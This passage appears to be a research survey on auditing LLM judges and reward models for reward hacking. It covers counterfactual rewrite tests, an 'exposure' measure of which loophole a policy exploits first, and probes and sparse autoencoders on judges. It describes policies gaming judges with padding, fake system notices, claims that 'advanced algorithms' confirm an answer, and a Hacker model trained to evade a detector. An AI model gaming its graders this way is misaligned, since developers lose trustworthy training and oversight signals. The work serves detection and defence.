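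Some of the changes in a policy's outputs may earn no reward. At OpenAI, goblin mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in samples with and without the Nerdy personality, although the company applied that reward only to samples with it. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents received a small reward for each message they sent and learned to send duplicates. Researchers reading the outputs noticed that the agents had also started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. An auditor who found only the diary entries could have spent a long time looking for a flaw in how the reward treats diaries.

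### Conspicuous habits and ordinary mistakes

A repetitive style is easy to notice but may be a poor guide to whether the answers are good. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, had GPT-4o read batches of policy outputs and look for strange text and repeated templates. Nearly all answers from their smallest Qwen policy began with "Unfortunately", followed by a phrase such as "I must inform you". Many of these answers were truthful. The researchers think the policy had learned an opening that earned a high reward regardless of what followed. That is a flaw in the reward, but an auditor who treated the opening as a sign of deception would have rejected many honest answers.

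The reverse problem, reward hacking that produces ordinary-looking outputs, is more serious. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained policies on grade-school math problems with judges not specially trained for the task. The policies exploited these judges with ordinary wrong solutions that contained no magic words or fake rules. Someone comparing early and late outputs for changes in style could easily miss this, and would have to work through the math to find the errors.

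CHERRL doesn't test this kind of exploit, because all its planted preferences leave a visible trace in the text. Wang, Hao and colleagues caution that their agent's strategy may not work on subtler exploits, which may require richer comparisons of meaning or help from human experts. In medicine or science, the person reading the outputs therefore needs to know the subject or have a way to check the claims.

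### No direct comparison with critiques

None of the CHERRL detectors saw a judge's critique, so the study can't show whether critiques would have revealed the exploits sooner or led to better descriptions of them. No published study appears to have compared the two sources directly, for example by giving some auditors a training run's critiques and others its outputs, then recording which exploits each group found. Liu, Yu and colleagues came closest by printing examples of both outputs and judgments, but they didn't test what an auditor could have learned from the judgments alone.

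Adding critiques to CHERRL as it stands wouldn't settle the question. The judge that checks for the planted feature is told what to look for, so its critiques would probably name the exploit. The judge that grades the answer doesn't affect the bonus, so a faithful critique from it wouldn't mention the exploit. A fair comparison needs a single judge that has the bias and writes the critiques. Researchers could train a judge to overrate a feature without telling it to, use it to train a policy, and give separate groups of auditors the critiques, the outputs, or both.

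## Adding or removing a suspected feature and rescoring

An auditor could test whether the phrase "feel free" or the extra length earned the reward in the CHERRL run by deleting the phrase, changing nothing else, and having the judge rescore the outputs. This test relies only on scores, so it works even when the judge's critique omits or mislabels the cause. It resembles the label-swapping experiments, except that the auditor edits the answer, which is the part the policy controls.

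Comparing the average scores of outputs with and without the feature cannot replace editing, as *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains, because the two groups may differ in other ways. If the negative film reviews in a dataset happen to contain more typos than the positive ones, a reward model that penalizes typos will seem to penalize negative reviews, even if sentiment has no effect on its scores.

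### How to run the test

1. Describe the feature narrowly enough that someone could edit it, such as "ends by inviting further questions".
2. Collect outputs with the feature and outputs without it, for the kind of prompts used in training.
3. Have a separate language model remove the feature from the first group and add it to the second, changing nothing else.
4. Read some of the rewrites to check that the feature changed and the content didn't.
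5. Have the training judge score every version, several times if its scores vary.
6. Average the changes in score, keeping removals and additions apart.

Reber and colleagues found that removing a feature and adding one can give quite different results. Removing a feature from high-reward samples measures how much it contributes to the rewards the policy now receives, while adding it to early outputs measures how much reward the policy could have gained by learning it.

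The result also depends on the choice of prompts. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open-weight reward model, strongly favored lists when users asked for a how-to guide, but not across a broad mix of prompts.

### Side effects of rewriting

The third step is the weak point, because language models often change more than they were instructed to. *VoirDire* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. A rewrite can accidentally change the content the judge is supposed to evaluate, or it can change another irrelevant feature along with the intended one.

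Reber and colleagues demonstrated the problem with film reviews. They planted typos in reviews that start with a vowel, then measured whether starting with a vowel affects a reward model's score, which it shouldn't. One of these reviews scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Anyone who took this difference at face value would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

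Their correction is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o put the opening vowel back, the typos stayed corrected, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, which is zero. For an output that has the feature:

naive effect = original score − score with the feature removed

corrected effect = score with the feature removed and put back − score with the feature removed

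Both versions in the second formula come from the rewriter, so the other changes it tends to make cancel out. For an output that lacks the feature, the auditor adds it, takes it out again, and subtracts the second rewrite's score from the first's. As the researchers added more typos, the estimate from single rewrites moved further from zero, but the corrected estimate stayed close to it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

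Reber and colleagues prove that the correction works under two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must follow the same pattern whether it adds or removes the feature, and their influence on the score must not depend on whether the feature is present. The first assumption fails if, for example, a rewriter adds emojis when it makes a text more cheerful and removes them when it makes the text gloomier. The correction would then count the effect of the emojis as an effect of cheerfulness.

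### The medical example with numbers

In the invented medical example, answers grew from 300 to 600 words during training while their mean score rose from 6.1 to 8.4. Suppose an auditor has a language model cut the answers from late in training to 300 words, then pad them back to 600 without adding information.

| Version of the late answers | Length | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 600 words | 8.4 |
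| Cut | 300 words | 7.2 |
| Cut, then lengthened again | 600 words | 8.1 |

The naive effect of length is 8.4 − 7.2 = 1.2 points. But the lengthened versions are as long as the originals and still score 0.3 points lower, so length can't explain the whole difference. The cut may have removed a useful warning, for instance. That warning would be missing from both rewritten versions, so its absence wouldn't change the corrected effect, which is 8.1 − 7.2 = 0.9 points. This is about 39% of the 2.3-point rise.

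The 39% figure is based on the assumption that extra words add as much to the scores of early answers as to those of late ones. The auditor can check this by padding the early answers to 600 words. If their scores also rise by about 0.9, the figure is more credible.

The result shows that the judge adds about 0.9 points for 300 more words of the kind this rewriter produces. The longer answers may deserve some of that increase, since the rewriter could have ignored its instructions and added dose limits. To find out, a clinician or a reference panel would have to compare the 300-word versions with the lengthened ones. If they find no improvement, the 0.9 points are bias.

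Even then, the auditor hasn't established reward hacking, because true quality may have risen too. The other 1.4 points could come from better medical advice or from a second exploit, such as flattery, and the length test can't distinguish between them.

### Scores that move after any edit

A language model's output can change after almost any edit, even one that preserves the meaning. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of cases. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, the answer changed in 14.1% of cases, a statistically indistinguishable rate, so the first result alone does not show gender bias.

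Yang and colleagues propose a control that an auditor of judges can also use, although they tested it on models that answer questions or classify text. The auditor also paraphrases the original texts, changing about the same share of the words as the targeted edit does, and checks whether the targeted edit has a larger effect. When Yang and colleagues applied this control to an earlier study of medical decisions, only 5 of 120 tests for sensitivity to gender and style remained significant. With the same control, they still found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

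The control matters most when an auditor counts changed verdicts, because random changes in either direction add to the count. In an average such as the 0.9 points for length, random rises and falls largely cancel out over many answers. Averaging doesn't remove the effects of changes a rewriter consistently makes, so the double rewrite is still necessary. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy also use rewriters from three different companies, because an effect that appears with all three is less likely to come from the peculiarities of one.

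### Preferences that people share

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) shows why a feature can have a real effect on the score without being a flaw. The researchers used double rewriting to test four reward models and three language-model judges, and had people compare 100 of the rewritten pairs for each feature. The models preferred the version with list formatting in 89.5% of cases, but people often preferred it too, and the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in only about 15% of cases. For vague answers, which make many broad claims instead of a few specific ones, the reward models conflicted with the majority more than half the time.

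Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy build this comparison into their definition of bias. A feature counts as a bias only if adding it raises the reward model's score and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version without it. They also automate the search for suspected features. One language model proposes features that seem more common in high-scoring answers, the researchers test them by rewriting answers, and another model proposes variations on the most promising ones.

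On prompts asking for political opinions, this search began with spelling mistakes, because one sampled answer contained a typo. Spelling mistakes lowered the score, but a later variation, extra spaces between words, raised it by 0.91 points. Triple spaces raised it by 0.41, although Claude preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time. An auditor reading critiques would be unlikely to suspect that extra spaces raise the score. In all, the researchers ran a final test of 17 candidates on new prompts, and 10 met both conditions.

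A confirmed feature may be a narrow case of a broader preference. For questions about made-up events, the search found a preference for brief quotations attributed to a named official. The researchers then tested invented specific details of any kind. Adding them raised the score by 2.52 points, but Claude preferred the invented version only 15.6% of the time. A developer who penalized only the quotations would have left most of this flaw in place.

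### Explanations tested by adding and removing

If an explanation correctly names a feature that raised an answer's score, adding that feature to a low-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from a high-scoring answer should lower its score. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations this way on three scalar reward models. A language model, the explainer, was given a prompt and two answers, was told which one had scored higher, and named three features that might be the reason. For each feature, a second language model added it to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one, and the reward model rescored both.

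A judge also saw the two answers and one named feature, without the scores, and chose which answer should score higher if only that feature counted. The table covers 300 pairs of answers per reward model. The trained explainer in each row is the one that passed both edit tests most often.

| Reward model | GPT-4o: passes both edits | Trained explainer: passes both edits | GPT-4o: feature picks out the higher-scoring answer | Trained explainer: feature picks out the higher-scoring answer |
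|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 35.6% | 48.4% | 74.6% | 91.6% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 35.0% | 41.4% | 79.2% | 86.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 38.1% | 45.3% | 76.9% | 87.5% |

About three-quarters of GPT-4o's features correctly picked out the higher-scoring answer, but only half as many passed both edit tests. GPT-4o usually noticed a real difference between the answers, but that difference may not have affected the score, so its explanations could be plausible without being faithful.

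To train their explainers, He and colleagues first had small models imitate GPT-4o's explanations. They then sampled several explanations for each pair, ran the edit tests, and trained the models to prefer explanations that passed. This second stage produced most of the improvement, but more than half of the resulting explanations still failed at least one test.

The tests are also fairly easy to pass. Any change in the expected direction counts, however small, so if edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of the explanations would pass both tests. The evaluation has no paraphrase control or double rewrite to show how much of the success rate comes from random score changes.

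In one of the paper's examples, an explanation passed both tests even though one rewrite changed more than the suspected feature. A user asks why waves are always on land, and according to the explanation, the better answer scored higher because it invited the user to specify the type of wave. Removing the invitation from that answer lowered its score by only 0.3 points. Adding one to the worse answer raised its score by 2.5, but the rewriter had also deleted an irrelevant question about whether the moon has water waves, and much of the gain may have come from that deletion. The rewrites averaged more than 9 out of 10 in the researchers' quality checks, but language models gave those ratings.

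The explainer infers the reward model's reasons from the outside, so these success rates don't measure how often a judge's own critiques are faithful. An auditor could apply the same test to a generative judge by taking each reason in its critique, adding or removing the feature that reason cites, and having the judge rescore the answer.

To find biases, He et al. kept the features that passed both tests on pairs where people had preferred the other answer. They found six suspected biases in RM-Mistral-7B, including padding and overly assertive wording. Training the model against them raised its accuracy on a reward-hacking benchmark from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so targeting the suspected biases helped, but most of the gain came from additional training alone.

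### When removing a feature changes nothing

A feature can matter even if removing it has no effect. Suppose a judge passes any answer that has headings or a stock disclaimer. If an answer has both, deleting the headings doesn't change the verdict, although the headings alone would have been enough to pass.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studied access-control and benefit rules under which a request can be denied for several reasons, each sufficient on its own. Under US public housing rules, for example, a family that has assets over the limit and also owns a suitable home is ineligible on either ground, so fixing one leaves the decision unchanged. In six of the seven rule systems studied, fixing one correct reason almost never reversed a denial that had several. Language-model judges don't apply such exact rules, so the study doesn't show how often this happens with them.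 Still, an auditor who removes one suspected feature and sees no change in the score should try removing several together, or adding one to an answer that has none.

When a feature is hard to edit out cleanly, the auditor can leave the output alone and change the judge's instructions or, with access to its weights, its internal activity. Wang, Shi and colleagues changed the instructions, adding a warning about empty claims before regrading answers. The warning accounted for nearly all of the drop in the policy's average score, and checking the judge's quoted evidence accounted for the rest. However, a warning may also make a judge stricter in general. Regrading some answers that the phrase search had not flagged would have shown how much of the drop came from added strictness.

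### Which flaw a policy exploits first

A judge may have a flaw that the policy never exploits, as happened with two of the preferences planted in CHERRL. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* uses a quantity called exposure to predict which flaw a policy will exploit first:

exposure = the policy's rate of producing a pattern × the judge's rate of accepting it

Multiplying exposure by the number of outputs per training step gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. With 256 outputs per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of outputs and fools the judge half the time is rewarded about 2.6 times per step on average.

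The researchers trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on math problems with whole-number answers. The judge compared each answer with a reference solution. The researchers tracked 14 kinds of empty answer, such as a lone "{", the opener "Thought process:" and a fake system notice.

The policy wrote such answers on its own in only 19 of about 175,000 outputs, and no exploitation appeared in the three runs that started from this natural behavior. The researchers therefore added the patterns to an earlier round of fine-tuning, where about a quarter of the examples contained them.

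The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of 36 training runs across seven judges. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure, but it was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only 6 runs and the one the policy produced most often in only 2.

Further runs with just two seeded patterns show why both rates matter. All the rows below use the same judge:

| Run | Pattern | Policy produces it | Judge accepts it | Expected rewards per step | Exploited first |
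|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Says that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes |
| A | Says that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| B | Says that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes |
| B | Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

An auditor who tested only the judge would have picked the wrong pattern in run A, and one who looked only at the policy would have picked the wrong one in run B. The researchers recorded their predictions for six such runs before training, and all six were correct.

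The judge's acceptance rate was still nearly as good as exposure at separating patterns that the policy exploited at some point from those it never did. It scored 0.94, compared with 0.97 for exposure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Exposure is mainly better for identifying the first exploit.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. One judge scored 97.9%, and the model it was built from scored 93.3%. On hard problems, however, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. The more accurate judge accepted the answer "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

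Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO partly explains this, because it reinforces a rewarded answer more strongly when few others in its group are rewarded. An accepted exploit on a hard problem is often one of those few, so it gets about 2.6 times as much reinforcement as one on an easy problem, where most answers earn a reward. An auditor checking for exploits should therefore include hard prompts.

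Auditing the judge alone is therefore not enough. Reber and colleagues make a similar point about their own method: a reward model's sensitivity to a feature doesn't determine how a policy trained on that model will behave. Someone also has to sample the policy before training and count how often it produces each pattern.

It is unclear how far the formula generalizes. The evidence comes from one small policy, and the researchers artificially raised the rate of every pattern. They also knew all 14 patterns in advance, and each pattern takes over the whole answer. The study doesn't test features such as length or flattery, which vary by degree and can appear in good answers.

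Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. The four runs set up like run A each had a less common pattern that the judge accepts more readily, and in three of them that pattern later replaced the first one. In two other runs, the researchers repeated the training with a rule that rejected the pattern the policy had exploited before. The policy began exploiting a different pattern, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. A developer therefore has to measure the remaining patterns again after fixing a flaw.

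## Looking inside the judge

Rewriting answers tests one feature at a time, and someone has to suspect that feature first. An auditor who has the judge's weights can also examine the numbers the judge computes while reading an answer. In principle, this could reveal a feature that nobody thought to test and that no critique mentions. However, most published work on this method concerns scalar reward models, which don't write critiques.

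### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand numbers long, and these lists are the model's internal activity. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers look for patterns across the whole list.

A linear probe looks for one property that the auditor has chosen:

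1. Collect examples with the property and examples without it, such as padded and concise answers.
2. Have the judge read them, and record its activity at one layer and one token.
3. Fit a weight to each number in the list, so that the weighted sum is high for examples with the property and low for the others.
4. Check the probe on new examples.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't require the auditor to choose a property:

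1. Record the judge's activity on a large number of texts.
2. Train an encoder that turns each list into a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and a decoder that rebuilds the original activity from the few that aren't.
3. Gather the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and have a person or a language model name what they share.

A scalar reward model usually ends with a weighted sum of its final activity. If the features rebuild that activity well, the score splits into one contribution per feature, plus a constant:

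score = sum of (feature activation × feature weight) + constant

Suppose three features are active when a reward model reads a medical answer, and the constant is zero:

| Feature | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| States dose limits | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Restates earlier advice | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Mentions a brand name | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

Almost half of the 3.1 score comes from the repetition feature, and setting that feature to zero would lower the score to 1.6. The brand-name feature is the most active of the three but contributes nothing. A probe for brand names would work well on this model, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model rewards brand names.

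### Editing features in scalar reward models

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built this sum into a reward model called SARM. They cut a Llama 3 model off at its middle layer, attached the encoder of a sparse autoencoder, and trained a weight for each feature on a dataset of preferred and rejected answers. They then used GPT-4o to name the features.

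To test whether they could control the scores, the researchers took the feature most strongly associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for safe answers to safety prompts rose, while other scores barely changed. The second result is the informative one, because changing a weight by design changes the score of any answer in which the feature is active. The largest version of SARM scored 73.6 on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1, so making the features readable didn't reduce accuracy.

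*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) examines existing reward models that score each step of a math solution. In one example, a reward model gave a score of 0.973 to a step that required a number to be both at least 5 and at most −5. The researchers labeled steps as hacked if they were wrong but scored highly, then looked for features whose activation differed between hacked steps and all others. They replaced the activations of these features with a range of typical values and averaged the resulting scores.

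This lowered the scores of hacked steps by about 0.04 on average and hardly affected the others, while editing random features did almost nothing. Even a drop this small can change which solution ranks first. When the corrected scores guided a search through possible solutions, average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on the MATH benchmark and from 77.9% to 79.5% on the easier GSM8K. The team did not train a policy on the corrected scores.

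In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used features to trace a reward model's behavior back to its training data. They ranked features by how much their activation differed between preferred and rejected answers in safety datasets, had GPT-4o rate the top ones for relevance to safety, and kept 32. They used these features to find the preference pairs that taught safety most strongly.

The researchers flipped the labels of the 5% of pairs selected using the features, then retrained a small reward model. Its safety accuracy fell from 92.3% to 71.8%, but its accuracy on ordinary chat did not fall. Flipping a random 5% left safety accuracy at 92.8%. The features therefore identify data that matters for safety, but the experiment is only indirect evidence that they drive the score, because the researchers did not edit the features themselves.

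### Training policies on a corrected reward

The strongest practical test is whether a policy trained on the corrected reward behaves better. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran this test for attributes named in advance, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. They trained an encoder with one feature for each attribute, then changed the reward model's final weights so that the score depended less on that attribute.

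The average answer of a Qwen3-4B policy grew from 274 to 331 words with the original reward, but only to 285 with the edited reward. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the answers from the edited-reward policy slightly higher for quality (4.53 against 4.29 out of 10). A Llama policy's answers became shorter and less sycophantic with the edited reward, at about the same quality. This method can correct a known bias but can't discover one that isn't on the list.

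In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a detector without listing the features it should look for. One model, the Hacker, learned to get high scores from a fixed reward model. A small neural network, the Auditor, took the reward model's internal activity as input and learned to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from good answers. The Hacker was also rewarded for evading the Auditor, so both had to keep adapting.

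The researchers then trained new policies and reduced the reward whenever the Auditor suspected an exploit. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reward | Reward reduced by the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 157 |
| Coding tasks gamed | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |

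Helpfulness stayed about the same in the sycophancy runs, and the share of coding problems solved rose slightly. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's outputs helped less, which suggests that the Auditor adds something beyond the extra data.

The Auditor also separated 500 good answers from 500 exploits with similarly high rewards. On average, it gave the good answers a 0.89 probability of being genuine and the exploits 0.21, while GPT-4, reading only the text, gave them 0.78 and 0.34. This comparison favors the Auditor, which had trained on such exploits. The good answers also came from an existing dataset and the exploits from the Hacker, so the Auditor may partly have learned to recognize the text's source. The policy results are more convincing because the Auditor chose among outputs of the same policy.

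An Auditor trained on sycophancy or length gaming was fairly good at detecting the other, with scores of 0.75 to 0.77 (0.5 is chance). Transfer to or from coding exploits was much weaker, at 0.55 to 0.62, so the Auditor may miss an exploit unlike those it was trained on. It also returns only a probability, so someone still has to read a flagged output to find out what is wrong.

All these methods need the reward model's weights. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, avoid this by reconstructing the reward from the policy's behavior. They train a new scoring network to pick the trained policy's answer from a set whose other answers come from the original policy. A sparse autoencoder then splits the network's score into contributions from individual features. They flag as suspect the features that contribute unusually heavily to the scores of 100–500 known examples of reward hacking.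 For length gaming, they found 22 such features, which fall, by GPT-4o's descriptions, into verbose elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and padded lists.

Retraining a policy with a penalty on the suspects cut the gap between the exploited reward and a reference reward from 1.86 to 0.41, compared with 1.08 for the best competing method. The reconstruction also ranked answers much as the real reward did, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.89.

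But the new network learns whatever distinguishes the trained policy from the original, including habits that earned no reward. For example, a reconstructed reward could give a positive weight to the duplicate diary entries that some agents started writing. Although IR³ uses internal features, it is closer to reading outputs than to looking inside the judge.

| Method | Did it find features without being given their names? | Did changing them change the score? | Did policy training improve? |
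|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Reward Adjustment | Yes, from labeled examples of hacking | Yes, slightly | Not tested |
| SARM | Yes | Yes, by design | Not tested |
| SAFER | Yes, within the chosen topic of safety | Not tested directly | Not tested |
| IR³ | Yes, from labeled examples of hacking | Only in the reconstructed reward | Yes |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | It flags outputs, not features | No feature edited | Yes |
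| BiasReducer | No | Yes | Yes |

### Feature names can mislead

A feature's name is an explanation, and it may be plausible but wrong. GPT-4o named one of SARM's features "Ethical considerations", and the feature has a positive weight. One of the three texts printed to illustrate it is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A policy in CHERRL learned to exploit this kind of closing. An auditor who searched the feature names for friendly closings would miss this feature, even though it raises the score of answers that end this way.

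SAFER's top-ranked feature has a similar problem. GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful material, but its positive score under the paper's formula means that it was more active in the answers preferred for safety. The feature may respond to any discussion of harm, including refusals. Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's relevance ratings with people's on 500 features, and more than 80% were identical. This shows that the ratings are reasonable, but not that the descriptions are right or that the features affect the judge's score.

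A recognizable attribute may also have no single feature of its own. When Liu, Miao and colleagues trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder and picked the best-matching feature for each attribute, the average correlation was only 0.26, compared with 0.55 for their encoder with assigned features. With their own encoder, changing the reward model along the direction that the decoder assigns to a feature improved accuracy on three bias benchmarks by about half a point, while using the direction in which the model's activity varied with the feature improved it by 6 to 16 points. A small contribution from a feature named "length" is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has no length bias.

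The number of features can be another obstacle. In the one layer for which Song and colleagues show the training curve, an average of about 3,600 features were still active at once. That is too many for a person to read as a list of reasons, although a statistical test can still pick out suspect features.

### What carries over to judges that write critiques

The additive form only partly applies to a generative judge, which writes its score as a token. If the judge writes a critique first, its activations at the score token reflect both the answer and the critique. For example, if the judge calls an answer thorough and then gives it an 8, splitting the score into features might attribute the 8 to a feature for praise in the preceding text, which would only point the auditor back to the critique. To find out why the judge praised the answer, the auditor would have to analyze the activations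 at earlier tokens.

Probes are easier to apply. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) used them on 50 open-weight generative judges. On an adversarial benchmark where the worse answer looks better, the judges' verdicts matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, while a probe of the judges' activity matched them 84.6% of the time. Much of the probe's accuracy came from surface features, since always choosing the shorter answer would have matched the labels 79.9% of the time. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a control with shuffled labels.

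The judges' activity contained information about which answer was better, but their verdicts often favored the worse one. This illustrates why a successful probe doesn't show what a judge relied on. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims: that a probe can read a property, that editing the activity changes the verdict, and that the judge used the property to decide. They establish the first two but not the third.

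Their edits are still useful to an auditor. Changing the judge's activity just past its middle layer was typically enough to flip a verdict, and the researchers could locate and switch off pathways that carry position and length bias. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) likewise found directions in the activity of three open-weight judges that correspond to scoring biases. Pushing the activity along these directions changed the scores, and control experiments showed that not just any disturbance would do the same.

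Reading the judge's internal activity may help less when the judge scores answers against a rubric. On two tasks where it did this one answer at a time, Mukherjee and Sitaram found that probes had no advantage over the judge's own scores.

These results don't show whether a judge's verdict is fixed before it writes its critique. "Halfway through the layers" is a point in the processing of one token, but the critique spans many tokens. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) comes closer to addressing this because its judges reasoned briefly and stated their confidence before choosing between two answers. Swapping the order of the answers changed 31–50% of the verdicts, depending on the judge.

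A probe of the judge's internal activity just before the verdict predicted which verdicts would flip, scoring 0.62 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. A predictor that combined stated confidence, the probabilities of the two verdicts, answer length and the judge's choice scored 0.51 to 0.78. The activity therefore contains information about position bias that the other signals lack. But the researchers did not check whether the judge's written reasoning mentioned the order of the answers, and they recorded the activity after the judge had written that reasoning.

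Answering the timing question requires recording the judge's hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the judge writes anything. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) did this with models that write programs. A probe scored 0.88 at predicting whether the code would pass its tests, compared with 0.66 for a prediction based on prompt length alone. Nobody seems to have published the equivalent experiment for a judge and its critique.

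Even if a probe could predict the verdict that early, the judge might not have decided yet. One answer may be so much better that any sensible reasoning would favor it. To tell the difference, the researchers would also have to edit the early activity and see whether the verdict changes, then repeat the edit with the critique held fixed and see whether it still changes.

The planted-cue experiments offer a good way to test for a bias that the critique omits. Llama 3 70B, one of the judges that followed date labels on factual answers without mentioning them, has public weights, so researchers could look for the label's effect in its activations, remove that effect, and check whether the verdicts stop following the date.

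## Length gaming and sycophancy under each kind of audit

Length gaming is much easier to recognize than sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. Anyone can count words, but the same answer can be honest with one user and pandering with another.

### Longer answers that score higher

If answers grow longer and score higher during training, as is common, a word count reveals the trend in minutes. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared medical answers to the same question, scored by the same judge, and controlled for which model wrote each answer. Answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places better and had rubric scores 0.59 higher. In six-turn medical conversations, they ranked 3 places better.

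A correlation between length and score doesn't show that a judge favors length, because a longer answer may contain more of what the question asked for. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), six model configurations answered 24 open-ended exam questions and then graded one another's answers. Length and score had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 within a question, but configurations that wrote more had no advantage over the others. This may be because incomplete answers are both shorter and worse, so length and score would rise together even if length didn't affect the judge's scores.

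Lin's judges graded against a rubric, which for most questions included the official answer. When Lin removed both the criteria and the official answers from 12 questions, the judges agreed with each other much less and gave higher scores. Lin's finding of no length bias may therefore not apply to judges without an answer key, and developers mostly use judges for tasks that have none. In clinical comparisons, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers were systematically longer even where they were no safer.

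To separate useful content from padding, an auditor can compare what happens when answers gain filler with what happens when they lose substance. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges two kinds of pairs:

- **Expansion:** 50 pairs of an answer and a version about 2.8 times as long that added elaboration but no new facts. An unbiased judge should call a tie or slightly prefer the short version.
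- **Truncation:** 25 pairs of a full answer and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. Here the longer version really is more complete.

All five judges chose the complete answer in 88–100% of the truncation pairs, but they differed on the expansion pairs. Llama 3.3 70B favored the padded version over the short one by 44 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 24. GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward the short version by 12 points, a net difference of only six pairs. A judge can therefore choose complete answers over truncated ones and still reward padding, so an auditor who tested only truncation would wrongly clear three of the five judges.

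Reward models can also be biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five scalar reward models on grade-school math. They paired a wrong solution with a correct one of about the same length, then with a correct one nearly three times as long. An older model chose the correct solution more often when it was long, but several newer ones chose it less often. Fein and colleagues attribute the newer models' results to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. A policy trained on such a model could learn to leave out useful explanation, and an auditor who only checks whether answers are getting longer would miss it.

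### What critiques call the extra length

The best measurements of how critiques describe longer answers come from the padding test by Tapwal and colleagues. There is little other evidence on wording. In *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025), GPT-4 chose between answers on behalf of imagined people. For AI professors, it tended to choose longer answers, and its reasoning used words such as "expert" unusually often. That could reflect a bias toward length or a reasonable guess about what professors want to read.

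A critique that calls an answer "detailed" may also accurately describe why the judge preferred it. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges that compare answers about images and found that they favor the more informative answer even when it is wrong. The judges were right more than 65% of the time on a benchmark where the more informative answer was the wrong one in 32% of pairs. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to just above chance. If a judge like this praises an answer's detail, the critique is faithful, but the judge hasn't checked whether the details are true.

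An obvious remedy is to tell the judge to ignore length. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) did this with two judges that compared simulated interviews. Longer interviews did very slightly worse, but interviews with longer individual utterances did better, and this effect was stronger. The instruction mentioned only the length of the conversation, so the judges may have followed it literally. The instruction may also have had no effect, and ruling that out would require scores from the same judges without it.

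More structured judging doesn't reliably reduce the preference for longer answers either. Soumik tried scoring by criteria, analysing step by step before the verdict, and swapping the order of the answers, but no strategy reduced the preference across all the judges.

No published study seems to have tested whether telling a judge to ignore length changes its scores or only its critiques. To test this, an auditor could have the judge score the same padded and unpadded answers with and without the instruction, then compare the score difference and how often the critiques praise detail or thoroughness. If the praise disappears but the padded answers keep their advantage, the instruction has made the critiques less useful without changing the reward.

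### The same question with the opinion reversed

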